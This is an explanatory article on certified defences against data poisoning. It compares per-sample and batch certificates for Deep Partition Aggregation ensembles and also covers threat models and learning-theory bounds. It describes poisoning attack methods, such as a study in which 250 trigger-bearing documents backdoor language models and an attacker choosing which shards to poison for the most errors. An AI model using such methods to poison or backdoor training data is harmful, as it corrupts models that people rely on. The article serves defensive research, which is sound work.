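# Why Per-Sample Poisoning Certificates Are Loose for Batches of Predictions, and How Batches Can Be Certified Jointly

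## What does a certificate against data poisoning guarantee?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters, adds or removes training examples to change what a machine-learning model predicts. A poisoning certificate is a mathematical proof that a given prediction stays the same under every such attack up to a stated size. Researchers have mostly certified one prediction at a time, then counted the certified predictions to describe how a model would perform under attack on a whole test set.

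Most of the models in question are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a small photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". A classifier learns from training examples, each an input paired with a label. When millions of examples come from the open web, nobody can check them all. In *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, a thesis at Imperial College London, Ooi cites a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a large model's training data by spending $60 on expired web domains.

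A small number of poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put a fixed number of poisoned documents in each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With only 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data, which is a good reason to state the size of an attack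 as a count.

### The budget

A certificate limits the attacker to a budget K, the largest number of training examples that the attacker may insert or delete. K bounds the size of the symmetric difference D △ D′ between the clean training set D and the poisoned training set D′, which is the set of examples that appear in one but not both. This size equals the number of insertions and deletions that turn D into D′, as Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) explain in *Run-Off Election*. The attacker may choose any D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ K, and the inserted examples can contain anything.

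*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts altering an example as two changes, because it means deleting the original and inserting the changed version. A budget of 10 then allows ten new images, ten deletions, five altered images, or a mixture. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) counts an alteration as one change, so ten alterations use a budget of 10 in that paper but 20 in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Figures from papers with different conventions need converting before they can be compared.

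These proofs also allow for a well-informed attacker. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) assume the attacker knows the model's architecture, the full dataset, the order of training and all the settings. This assumption requires no extra work from the defender, because a proof about every D′ within the budget already covers whichever one the attacker would choose.

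### A proof instead of a test

Most defences against poisoning are heuristics. Some filter out training examples that look out of place, and others change the training procedure so that a few bad examples carry less weight. Their designers test them against the attacks known at the time, but an attacker who knows the defence can design a new attack to get around it, for instance by crafting examples that pass the filter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, write that new attacks have broken most heuristic defences. Because a stronger attack than those tested may exist, testing tends to overstate how much poison a model withstands. A certificate may understate this amount, but it does not overstate it.

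Write f<sub>D</sub>(x) for the label that a model trained on D gives to the input x. A certificate of size K for x is a proof that

$$f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x) \quad \text{for every } D' \text{ with } |D \triangle D'| \le K.$$

Obtaining a certificate does not require running an attack. Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments on clean data, which they describe as common practice for certified defences.

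The definition requires a prediction to be stable, not correct. If a model mistakes a frog for a deer, that prediction can still have a large certificate. D doesn't have to be clean either, as Ghitu and Wicker stress for the voting method described below. Distance between datasets is the same in both directions, so if D contains K poisoned insertions, the clean set lies within K of D, and a certificate of size K proves that training on the clean set would have given the same label.

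Levine and Feizi distinguish this type of certificate from an older family of guarantees that bound a model's average accuracy with high probability, assuming that the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution. A certificate for a single prediction does not need this assumption, but it covers only the input it was computed for.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

Most later work builds on Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced. DPA limits the influence of any one poisoned example.

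1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning a piece of data into a whole number, assigns each training example to one of M shards. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by M.
2. The same training procedure runs on each shard separately and yields M base models.
3. On a test input, each base model casts one vote for a class. The ensemble predicts the class with the most votes. In a tie it predicts the class with the smaller index, meaning its number in the list of classes.

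The proof requires that a shard the attacker has not touched always produce the same vote. An example's shard must therefore depend on that example alone. If the defender assigned examples to shards in rotation, deleting the first one would move every later example to a different shard, which could change all M models. Training must also be repeatable, but a neural network normally comes out slightly different on every run. Levine and Feizi make training repeatable by sorting the examples in each shard beforehand and fixing the random seed, with a different seed for each shard.

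Under these conditions, inserting or deleting one example changes exactly one shard. Working out how a single example affects a deep network is difficult, so DPA assumes that an attacker who inserts or deletes even one example in a shard controls the vote of the base model trained on that shard, for every input.

This assumption is harsh, since a network trained on a thousand images will seldom change its answer because of one. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, measured how much it weakens certificates against attacks that only flip labels. For certain very wide networks, they calculated how many flips each base model actually withstands. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using these counts with ten shards gave a median certificate up to 26.5%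 larger than using 1,000 shards under the harsh assumption. The assumption is still useful because it stays valid for any repeatable training method and any architecture.

### From votes to a certificate

Suppose that the predicted class c has n<sub>c</sub> votes and a rival class c′ has n<sub>c′</sub>. An attacker with budget K can change at most K shards and so controls at most K votes. The most damaging use is to move votes from c to c′, because each of them narrows the gap by two. A vote moved to c′ from some third class narrows it by only one. In the worst case the totals after the attack are n<sub>c</sub> − K and n<sub>c′</sub> + K, and c still wins if

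$$n_c - K \;\ge\; n_{c'} + K + \mathbf{1}[c' < c].$$

The last term is the tie-break. It equals 1 if the rival has the smaller index, and would therefore win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Solving for K, taking the most dangerous rival and rounding down to a whole number gives the certificate that Levine and Feizi prove:

$$\mathrm{Cert}(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

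The vote gap is the number of votes for the predicted class minus the number for the runner-up class. Apart from the tie-break, the certificate is half this gap, rounded down.

Suppose an ensemble has 50 shards, and their base models give a test image 31 votes for cat, 12 for dog and 7 for fox. The vote gap is 19, and the certificate is 9. An attacker who places nine poisoned images in nine shards that voted for cat can bring the totals to 22 for cat and 21 for dog, but the prediction is still cat. A tenth image can bring them to 21 for cat and 22 for dog, which changes the prediction to dog. Changing it to fox would take at least twelve images because fox has fewer votes.

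The tie-break makes no difference here because the gap is odd. If one fox vote had gone to dog instead, the gap would be 18, and nine changes would tie cat and dog at 22 votes each. The certificate would then be 9 if cat has the smaller index and 8 if dog does. Ghitu and Wicker state a simpler condition, a vote gap of at least 2K + 1, which treats every tie as a loss. For a gap of 19, it also gives K = 9.

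Under the assumption about shards, 9 is the best possible guarantee in the original example. The hash function is public, so an attacker can adjust an image's pixels until it falls into the desired shard, and ten well-placed images change the label. Researchers call a bound like this tight, meaning that some attack allowed by the stated assumptions succeeds with one more image than the bound covers.

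The same certificate covers only four altered images. Each alteration counts as two changes because the old and new versions of the image may fall into different shards and affect two votes. The certificate covers nine flipped labels, because the pixel-sum hash ignores labels, so a relabelled image stays in its shard and can affect only one vote.

### From certificates to a test-set figure

A certificate for one cat picture is of limited use to somebody who wants to know how well a model holds up. Papers therefore report certified accuracy: the share of test points that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates are at least K. For N test points x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>N</sub> with true labels y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>N</sub>,

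$$\mathrm{CA}(K) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_D(x_i) = y_i]\cdot \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{Cert}(x_i) \ge K].$$

A test point counts only if its prediction is both correct and stable, which excludes the frog that the model stably calls a deer and any correct prediction that rests on a narrow vote. Every counted point keeps its correct label whichever poisoned training set the attacker chooses within the budget, so accuracy on the whole test set cannot fall below CA(K).

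For DPA with 50 shards on CIFAR-10, Rezaei and colleagues report per-sample certified accuracies of 58.07% at K = 5, 46.44% at K = 10, 33.46% at K = 15 and 19.36% at K = 20. The test set has 10,000 images, so 46.44% at K = 10 means that 4,644 of them are provably still classified correctly after any ten insertions or deletions among the 50,000 training images. Over 16 repetitions of training, the standard deviation was about 0.2 percentage points.

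Even a unanimous vote yields a certificate of at most M/2, so using more shards raises the largest possible certificate. But it also leaves fewer examples in each shard, which makes the base models weaker and less likely to agree. Levine and Feizi's results show both effects. The median certificate in the table is the budget at which certified accuracy, again computed per sample, is 50%. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes.

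| Dataset | Shards (M) | Average examples per shard | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
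| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On the digits, going from 1,200 to 3,000 shards raises the median certificate and slightly lowers accuracy. On the photographs, raising the number of shards to 1,000 leaves the ensemble with fewer than half the test images right even without poison, so no median certificate exists. The difference between 448 and 9 comes more from the difficulty of the task than from the method, because a digit classifier can learn something useful from 50 examples, while a photograph classifier needs far more. Later variants that let shards overlap, or that hold a run-off between the two leading classes, improve on these results.

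Jia and colleagues get such certificates from bagging instead of fixed shards. They train each base model on a random subsample of the training set and derive each certificate from the lead of the top class across all possible subsamples. They estimate that lead from a limited number of base models (1,000 in their main experiments), so their certificates hold with a chosen confidence, by default 99.9% for the whole test set at once, whereas DPA's hold with certainty. They too report the share of test points that are both correct and certified, which is 91.1% on MNIST against 100 poisoned examples.

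A certified accuracy of 46.44% at K = 10 is a lower bound that an attacker with ten insertions may not be able to reach. Levine and Feizi note that their count lets the attacker use the budget separately for each test image, so the model's accuracy under any one poisoned training set may well be higher.

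## Why do individual certificates undercount the predictions that survive?

The per-sample count gives the attacker a fresh budget for every test point, but the defender trains only once and uses the resulting ensemble to label the whole batch. Ooi notes that a real attacker has to decide which base models to poison, and how heavily, before any evaluation. A per-sample certificate also covers an imaginary attacker who chooses which base models to poison after seeing the votes on a test point.

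With adversarial examples, an attacker makes small changes to test inputs and can realistically attack each input separately. But a single poisoned training set influences every prediction, which is why Chen and colleagues call poisoning attacks "naturally global".

### Two ways to take the worst case

Let e<sub>i</sub>(D′) equal 1 if a model trained on D′ mislabels the test point x<sub>i</sub>, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case batch error is the largest share of the batch that any single poisoned training set can make the model mislabel:

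$$E_{\text{batch}}(K) = \max_{|D \triangle D'| \le K} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(D').$$

The per-sample count takes the maximum separately for each test point and averages afterwards:

$$E_{\text{sample}}(K) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{|D \triangle D'| \le K} e_i(D').$$

This second formula contains N separate maximisations, and each may have a different maximiser D′. A test point is breakable if some D′ within the budget makes the model mislabel it. E<sub>sample</sub>(K) is the share of breakable points. A point the clean model already mislabels counts as breakable, because D is within the budget. If the per-sample certificates are tight, 1 − E<sub>sample</sub>(K) is the per-sample certified accuracy CA(K).

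Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, define certified accuracy as the lowest accuracy that any one poisoned training set can cause, which is 1 − E<sub>batch</sub>(K). They treat the share of individually certified points as a lower bound on it. The proof that this bound is valid takes two lines. For every test point and every D′ within the budget,

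$$e_i(D') \;\le\; \max_{|D \triangle D''| \le K} e_i(D'').$$

Averaging over the test points turns the right-hand side into E<sub>sample</sub>(K), which does not depend on D′, so the inequality also holds for the D′ that makes the left-hand side largest:

$$E_{\text{batch}}(K) \;\le\; E_{\text{sample}}(K).$$

E<sub>batch</sub>(K) and E<sub>sample</sub>(K) are equal exactly when a single poisoned training set D′ within the budget breaks every breakable point. Any one D′ can break only breakable points, so its error reaches the share of breakable points only if it breaks all of them.

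Jia, Liu and colleagues use two test points to show that certifying predictions jointly can give a strictly higher certified accuracy than certifying them individually. Suppose an attacker can make the model mislabel either point but doesn't have the budget to do both at once. The certified accuracy is 0 when the points are certified one at a time and 1/2 when they are certified together.

The same choice between separate and joint maximisation arises outside voting ensembles. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) is a framework that bounds how far poisoned data can move a model's parameters. It too measures an attacker's success as a fraction of test points, which can be bounded either point by point or over the whole batch.

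The gap is also what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. Suppose we draw one test point at random and the attacker wins if the model mislabels it. An attacker who learns which point it is before poisoning the data can win with probability E<sub>sample</sub>(K), while one who has to poison the data first can win with probability at most E<sub>batch</sub>(K). The difference is the value to the attacker of knowing the point in advance. An attacker who cares about only one prediction has this knowledge, so the per-sample certificate is the right guarantee for that prediction.

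A batch certificate gives a better figure than individual certificates do against the same attacker, who can choose from the same poisoned training sets in both calculations. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) makes this point about classifiers that learn new classes from a handful of labelled examples, where the attacker has to divide the budget among the classes. Per-sample certification allows a different division for each test point, but a real attacker has to use one division for all of them, and batch certification includes that constraint.

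### An example with five shards

Suppose a DPA ensemble with five shards, numbered 1 to 5, classifies ten test points into two classes. On every point, three base models vote for the correct class and two for the wrong one, so without poison the ensemble labels all ten points correctly. A different set of three models is correct on each point, which covers all ten ways to choose three from five. Each point is named after the shards whose models vote correctly on it: 123, 124, 125, 134, 135, 145, 234, 235, 245 and 345.

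Every vote is 3 to 2, so every vote gap is 1. Half of 1 rounded down is 0, so no point is certified against even one poisoned example. These certificates are tight, because one inserted example is enough to break any one of the ten points. To break point 123, for example, the attacker inserts an example into shard 1, 2 or 3 and flips that shard's vote, which turns a 3–2 win into a 2–3 loss. The per-sample certified accuracy at K = 1 is therefore 0%.

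But an attacker with one poisoned example has to choose one shard. Suppose it is shard 1. The attack removes a correct vote from 123, 124, 125, 134, 135 and 145, so the ensemble mislabels these six points. Shard 1 was already voting for the wrong class on 234, 235, 245 and 345, so controlling its vote there doesn't help the attacker, and these four of the ten points survive. Any other shard would give the same result, because each shard votes correctly on exactly six points. The certified accuracy for the batch is therefore 40%.

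With K = 2, the attacker does best to poison two different shards. Poisoning shards 1 and 2 breaks every point with a 1 or a 2 in its name and leaves only point 345, so 10% of the batch survives. With K = 3, the attacker leaves only two shards clean, and no predictions survive because two correct votes out of five cannot win.

| Budget K | Points with a per-sample certificate | One of the best attacks | Points that survive it | Certified accuracy for the batch |
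|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | none | all ten | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | shard 1 | 234, 235, 245, 345 | 40% |
| 2 | 0 | shards 1 and 2 | 345 | 10% |
| 3 | 0 | shards 1, 2 and 3 | none | 0% |

Ooi gives a smaller example with three base models and three test images. At K = 1, the per-sample figure is again 0%, but the batch figure is 33%.

One formula covers both examples. Take two classes, an odd number of shards M, and a batch in which every point wins by a single vote, with m = (M + 1)/2 correct votes. If the attacker picks K shards at random, the probability that a given point survives is the probability that the attacker misses all m of the shards that vote correctly on it:

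$$\frac{\binom{M-K}{m}}{\binom{M}{m}}, \qquad m = \frac{M+1}{2}.$$

The attacker's best choice of shards does at least as much damage as a random choice does on average, so no more than this fraction of such a batch can survive. A batch with one point for every possible majority reaches this limit, because every choice of K shards damages it equally. The five-shard batch is therefore as favourable to the defender as a batch of one-vote wins can be.

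At K = 1, the fraction simplifies to (M − 1)/(2M), which is 33% for three shards, 40% for five and 49% for 51. Joint certification can therefore guarantee that slightly less than half of these narrow wins survive one poisoned shard. With 51 shards, the limit falls to about 24% at K = 2 and 11% at K = 3.

### What determines the size of the gap

The attacker fails to break the whole batch at K = 1 because different points depend on different shards. Suppose instead that shards 1, 2 and 3 vote correctly on all ten points and shards 4 and 5 vote wrongly on all ten. The totals are still 3 to 2 and the per-sample certificates are still 0, but now one poisoned example in shard 1 breaks all ten points. In the earlier batch, 40% of the points survived with the same vote totals, so a batch certificate has to use the full record of which base model cast which vote to distinguish the two cases.

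*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) shows the same for attacks on test inputs. It studies models that make many predictions from one input, such as a label for every pixel in a photograph. The attacker can submit only one altered photograph, just as a poisoner can submit only one training set. If each pixel's certificate gives only a radius, which is the size of the change its label withstands, the joint calculation gives exactly the same number as counting the individual certificates. It can improve on that count only by using information about which parts of the photograph each label depends on.

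Their analysis also separates two reasons why a count can fall short. In the notation for poisoning, let S<sub>i</sub> be the set of poisoned training sets that provably leave prediction i unchanged. Then, with every minimum running over the D′ within the budget,

$$\min_{D'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_{D'}(x_i) = f_D(x_i)] \;\ge\; \min_{D'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[D' \in S_i] \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{D'} \mathbf{1}[D' \in S_i].$$

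The left-hand expression is the number of predictions that survive the worst attack, and the right-hand one is the per-sample count. The first inequality can be strict because S<sub>i</sub> may omit poisoned training sets that would do no harm. For DPA, this happens because of the pessimistic assumption that one bad example gives the attacker a base model's vote. The second inequality can be strict because the per-sample count lets the attacker choose a separate D′ for each prediction. A more realistic model of how poison affects a network would reduce the first loss but not remove the second. In the five-shard example, the second loss accounts for the whole gap because every per-sample certificate is tight.

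Predictions that depend on entirely separate data can produce much larger gaps. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) studies graph neural networks, which label each node of a network, such as a paper in a citation network, using information from nearby nodes. Changes in one region cannot affect labels in a distant region, so an attacker trying to change labels everywhere soon uses up the allowed changes. On the Citeseer citation network, joint certification raised the average number of certifiable feature deletions from 7 to 351.

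Voting ensembles offer less separation because every base model votes on every test point. Any two sets of three shards out of five share at least one shard, so in the five-shard case one poisoned example can break any two points together. More generally, with two classes and an odd number of shards, an attacker who can break each of two points separately can also break both at once. A gap then requires at least three test points, so Ooi's example is the smallest possible. With more classes, the winning class may have far fewer than half the votes, and the correct votes on two points can come from entirely different shards.

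Attacks on different nodes of a graph can also conflict directly. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues note that an attacker may need to insert certain links to change one label and leave out the same links to change another. DPA rules out such conflicts inside a shard by assuming that an attacker who poisons the shard controls its base model's vote on every test point independently. In practice, one trained model would have to produce all those wrong votes. A batch certificate for DPA therefore accounts for the difficulty of deciding where to put the poison, but not for the difficulty of making one poisoned shard cause every desired error.

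The gap also depends on the attacker's budget, K. In the five-shard example, it is zero at K = 0 because the attacker can't break anything, 40 percentage points at K = 1, 10 at K = 2 and zero again at K = 3. A larger budget makes more points breakable, but it also gives the attacker more combinations of shards to choose from. Chen and colleagues explain that the number of possible attacks grows exponentially with the budget, so a large budget probably allows some attack that breaks most of the breakable points. With 40 base models on a two-class bank marketing dataset, their joint calculation lowered the number of predictions an attacker could change by 34.2% at K = 2 but by only 3.16% at K = 10.

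Real batches mix narrow and wide vote gaps, and the points that benefit most from joint certification are those whose certificates fall just short of the budget. With five shards again and an attacker who can poison two (K = 2), there are ten possible pairs to poison. A point with a 3–2 vote survives only if the attacker picks the two shards that already vote wrongly on it. A point with a 4–1 vote has a certificate of 1, so it can also be broken, but only if the attacker poisons two of the four shards that vote correctly. It survives the four pairs that include the shard already voting wrongly. The per-sample count excludes both points, although the 4–1 point withstands four times as many of the possible attacks.

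### Batches with no gap

A batch of one has only one maximum to take, so E<sub>batch</sub>(K) and E<sub>sample</sub>(K) are the same expression. Chen et al. and Ooi both recover the per-sample certificate by running their joint calculations on a single test point.

Joint certification also gains nothing when the same K shards vote correctly on every breakable point, because the attacker can break all of those points by poisoning those K shards. A batch of nearly identical photographs would probably come close to this, since each base model would tend to vote the same way on all of them. On graphs, the joint certificate of Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues likewise reduces to the count if every label depends on the entire graph.

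The per-sample and joint counts agree when the budget is very large, because both are zero. Chen and colleagues prove that once an attacker can reach more than half of the base models, their certificate covers none of the predictions in the batch. In DPA this takes three poisoned examples with five shards and 26 with 50 shards. The per-sample count is also zero at these budgets, since no per-sample certificate can exceed M/2. The counts also agree when the budget is no larger than the smallest per-sample certificate in the batch, because both methods then certify every prediction.

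### When every prediction must stay the same

Some uses require every prediction in the batch to stay the same. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of a language model that writes laboratory instructions, where changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 grams matters even if no other word changes. The model produces text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is a separate prediction, and none of them may change.

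For this requirement, per-sample certificates lose nothing. Let r<sub>i</sub> be the largest budget at which no attack can change prediction i, and let R be the largest budget at which no attack can change any prediction in the batch. Then

$$R = \min_{i} \, r_i.$$

If K is at most the smallest r<sub>i</sub>, no poisoned training set within the budget changes any prediction. If K is larger, some poisoned training set within the budget changes the weakest prediction, which is enough to violate the requirement. Because the attacker needs to change only one prediction, having to use the same training set for all of them makes the attack no harder. In symbols, let e<sub>i</sub>(D′) now equal 1 if training on D′ changes prediction i, and 0 otherwise. The attacker succeeds if the maximum of e<sub>i</sub>(D′) over both D′ and i is 1. Swapping the order of two maxima never changes the result, but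 swapping a maximum and a sum can.

Ghitu and Wicker use this minimum to certify a stretch of text. They define a token's radius as the smallest number of changes to the training data that can alter the token, which is r<sub>i</sub> + 1 in the notation here, and the stretch's radius as the smallest radius among its tokens. They describe the resulting bound as tight under the usual assumption about shards. When the individual certificates give only lower bounds on r<sub>i</sub>, their minimum is also only a lower bound, and improving it requires a better certificate for the prediction with the smallest bound.

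In the five-shard example every r<sub>i</sub> is 0, so R is 0. One poisoned example can change at least one prediction, and joint analysis cannot alter that. Joint analysis helps when some predictions are allowed to change. To break at least t of the ten points, an attacker needs one poisoned example for t up to 6, two for t from 7 to 9, and three for t = 10. The best lower bound available from per-sample certificates alone is one more than the t-th smallest certificate, which in this batch is one for every t. When the certificates are tight, this bound is exact for t = 1 but may be too low for larger t.

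## What changes when the attacker wants many errors instead of one?

In the five-shard example, an attacker with one poisoned example can break any one of the ten points, but at most six at once. Which fact matters to a defender depends on whether the attacker wants one particular error or many.

A threat model is the set of assumptions a proof makes about the attacker, and it has three parts. Capability is what the attacker can alter, which here means any K insertions or deletions. The objective is what the attacker wants to achieve. Timing is what the attacker knows when committing to one poisoned training set. Chen and colleagues state capability and objective separately, and they give the same capability to an attacker who wants to change one prediction as to one who wants to change as many as possible.

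### Four goals

As before, e<sub>i</sub>(D′) is 1 if training on D′ makes the model mislabel x<sub>i</sub>, and every maximum runs over the training sets D′ within the budget. An attacker with one chosen target x<sub>t</sub> can succeed if

$$\max_{D'} \; e_t(D') = 1.$$

An attacker may instead want as many errors as possible in a chosen subgroup G, such as all the test images of one class:

$$\max_{D'} \; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} e_i(D').$$

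If G is the whole batch, this is an attack on overall accuracy, and the formula gives E<sub>batch</sub>(K). Some attackers need every member of G to go wrong at once. A fraudster's scheme might work only if a bank's filter passes every payment in a chain. Such an attacker can succeed if

$$\max_{D'} \; \min_{i \in G} \; e_i(D') = 1,$$

which requires a single D′ that breaks every member. One correctly labelled member with a certificate of at least K is enough to defeat this attack.

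The table shows how far each goal is within reach in the five-shard example.

| Goal | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabel point 123 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| As many errors as possible among 123, 124 and 345 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| As many errors as possible among all ten points | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mislabel 123, 124 and 345 together | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
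| Mislabel all ten points together | fails | fails | succeeds |

The best attack also depends on the attacker's goal. Poisoning shard 4 causes six errors, the most that one example can cause, but it leaves point 123 correct because shard 4 already voted wrongly on that point.

A guarantee for a whole batch can therefore be weak for a subgroup. Suppose a certificate proves that 90% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images stay correctly labelled. It still allows 1,000 errors, which could include all 1,000 trucks in the test set. A defender who cares about trucks has to certify them as a separate batch.

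Researchers use "targeted" for more than one of these goals. Ooi applies it to attacks on a subset of the test data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, apply it to attacks on a single test input. Their attacker also wants that input to receive a particular wrong label and all other predictions to stay the same. These extra demands only make the attack harder, so a certificate that ignores them remains valid. Backdoor attacks change the attacker's capability as well as the goal, because the attacker also adds a trigger to the test input.

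### One threat model or two?

Sources seem to disagree about how the two kinds of certificate differ. Chen and colleagues call the attack on a whole test set "more general and critical" than the attack on one prediction, and write that it is believed to be more harmful. Ooi objects to an attacker who picks base models after seeing the votes. According to *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, both kinds of certificate assume the same threat model.

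The conflict between the three accounts mostly disappears once we separate the attacker's capability, objective and timing. All three share a threat model in the sense that the attacker has the same capability. They differ in the attacker's objective and in what the attacker knows about the test points before committing to an attack.

Chen and colleagues are right that the attack on a test set is more general, because a single target is a test set of size one. But a guarantee for the larger set does not apply to each point in it. In the five-shard example, four of the ten points survive any one poisoned example, but no particular point is guaranteed to survive. Whether attacking the whole set does more harm depends on how serious each error is. A bank, for example, may lose more from one large fraudulent loan than from a hundred small mistakes.

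Ooi's objection needs a more careful reading. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, set out the order of events for an attack on one known target:

1. Nature draws a training set and a test example from the same population.
2. The attacker sees both and alters part of the training set.
3. The learner trains on the altered set without knowing the target.
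4. The learner labels the target.

This attacker must commit before training but does not need the defender's predictions to do so. An attacker who knows the data and the training procedure can train the clean ensemble privately and count its votes on the target. It is therefore realistic to assume that the attacker chooses base models to suit one known target. The attacker cannot choose again for a second target unless the defender retrains, so the per-sample count is unrealistic only when it describes one attacker facing the whole batch.

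Retraining could make even the per-sample count realistic. If a company retrained its model every night and the attacker targeted one prediction each day, the attacker could prepare a different training set for each prediction, provided the budget was renewed every night.

Between knowing the exact target and knowing nothing lies the attacker who knows only which group the test point will come from. If the batch is split into groups, this attacker can succeed with probability

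$$\sum_{G} \frac{|G|}{N} \; \max_{D'} \; \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} e_i(D').$$

The formula gives E<sub>batch</sub>(K) when one group contains every point, and E<sub>sample</sub>(K) when each of the N points is its own group. In the five-shard example, suppose 123, 124 and 345 form one group and the other seven points form another. With one poisoned example, the attacker can break two points in the smaller group, or five in the larger group by poisoning shard 5. An attacker who knows only which group a random point is in therefore has a 70% chance of breaking it, compared with 60% for one who knows nothing about the point and 100% for one who knows which point it is.

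### The case for per-sample certificates

An attacker may have a single target and gain nothing from lowering the model's accuracy elsewhere. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, describe a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get one application approved, and a marketing campaign that wants a language model to associate one product with good experiences. Chornomaz and colleagues describe a business that plants fake likes and comments on a social network to get its content shown to particular users.

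Attackers also have a reason to avoid causing many errors. Xu and colleagues point out that an attack on one input barely changes a model's overall performance, while Ooi notes that users can easily detect an attack on overall accuracy. A defender who monitors test accuracy might catch an attack that causes 1,000 errors but miss one that causes a single error.

The per-sample figure counts the bank applicants who could each have obtained a wrong decision through a separate attack. To know how many wrong decisions one attack could cause, the bank needs the batch figure.

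### What learning theory says about one target

Results in learning theory provide separate evidence that the attacker's goal matters. They concern the smallest error that any learning method can guarantee when an attacker controls a share η of n training examples. The papers below count a replaced example as one change, so η = 1% means the attacker can replace one example in a hundred.

The answer depends on how flexible the classifiers are, which VC dimension measures. A class of two-label classifiers shatters a set of inputs if every possible labelling of those inputs is produced by some classifier in the class. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Classifiers that split a line at one point, labelling everything on the left 0 and everything on the right 1, have d = 1. They can give a single input either label, but they can never label the left of two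 inputs 1 and the right one 0. Classifiers with straight-line boundaries in a plane have d = 3.

Hanneke and colleagues measure the error under an attack on one known target as

$$\Pr_{D,\,(x,y)}\big[\text{some } D' \text{ within the budget gives } f_{D'}(x) \neq y\big],$$

where D is a random training set and (x, y) a random test example. This is E<sub>sample</sub> with a whole population in place of N test points. They assume that some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data, which learning theorists call the realizable case. They prove that the best achievable error is then proportional to dη, up to constant factors. One learner keeps the error below a constant times dη for every such population, provided that n is at least 1/η. For every class except a few trivial ones, there is also a population on which no learner can get below another constant times dη, or below 1% if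 that is smaller.

When the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, the factor d disappears. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) restates and sharpens the classical results. Under malicious noise, the attacker writes each training example with probability η. The best achievable error is about η/(1 − η) for a learner that outputs a fixed classifier, and half that for one whose classifier may make random choices. Under nasty noise, the attacker also picks which examples to corrupt, and the corresponding errors are about 2η and 1.5η. In all these cases, d affects only how many examples the learner needs. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, gives Kearns and Li's result that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the rate of malicious noise exceeds 2ε/(1 + 2ε). Rearranging this gives ε = η/(2(1 − η)), which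 matches Blanc's figure for randomised classifiers and also does not contain d.

The fairest comparison is with nasty noise. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) study an attacker who replaces training examples after learning the target, and they describe this attacker as essentially the targeted version of nasty noise. The best guarantee therefore goes from about 2η to a constant times dη when the attacker knows the target.

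### Where the extra factor comes from

An attacker who knows the target can use the whole budget on the few training examples that affect its prediction. Suppose a training set of 100,000 examples contains 80,000 copies of one common input and 200 copies of each of 100 rare inputs, and test points come in the same proportions. The labels of different inputs are unrelated, so d is 101, and the learner gives each input the majority label among its copies.

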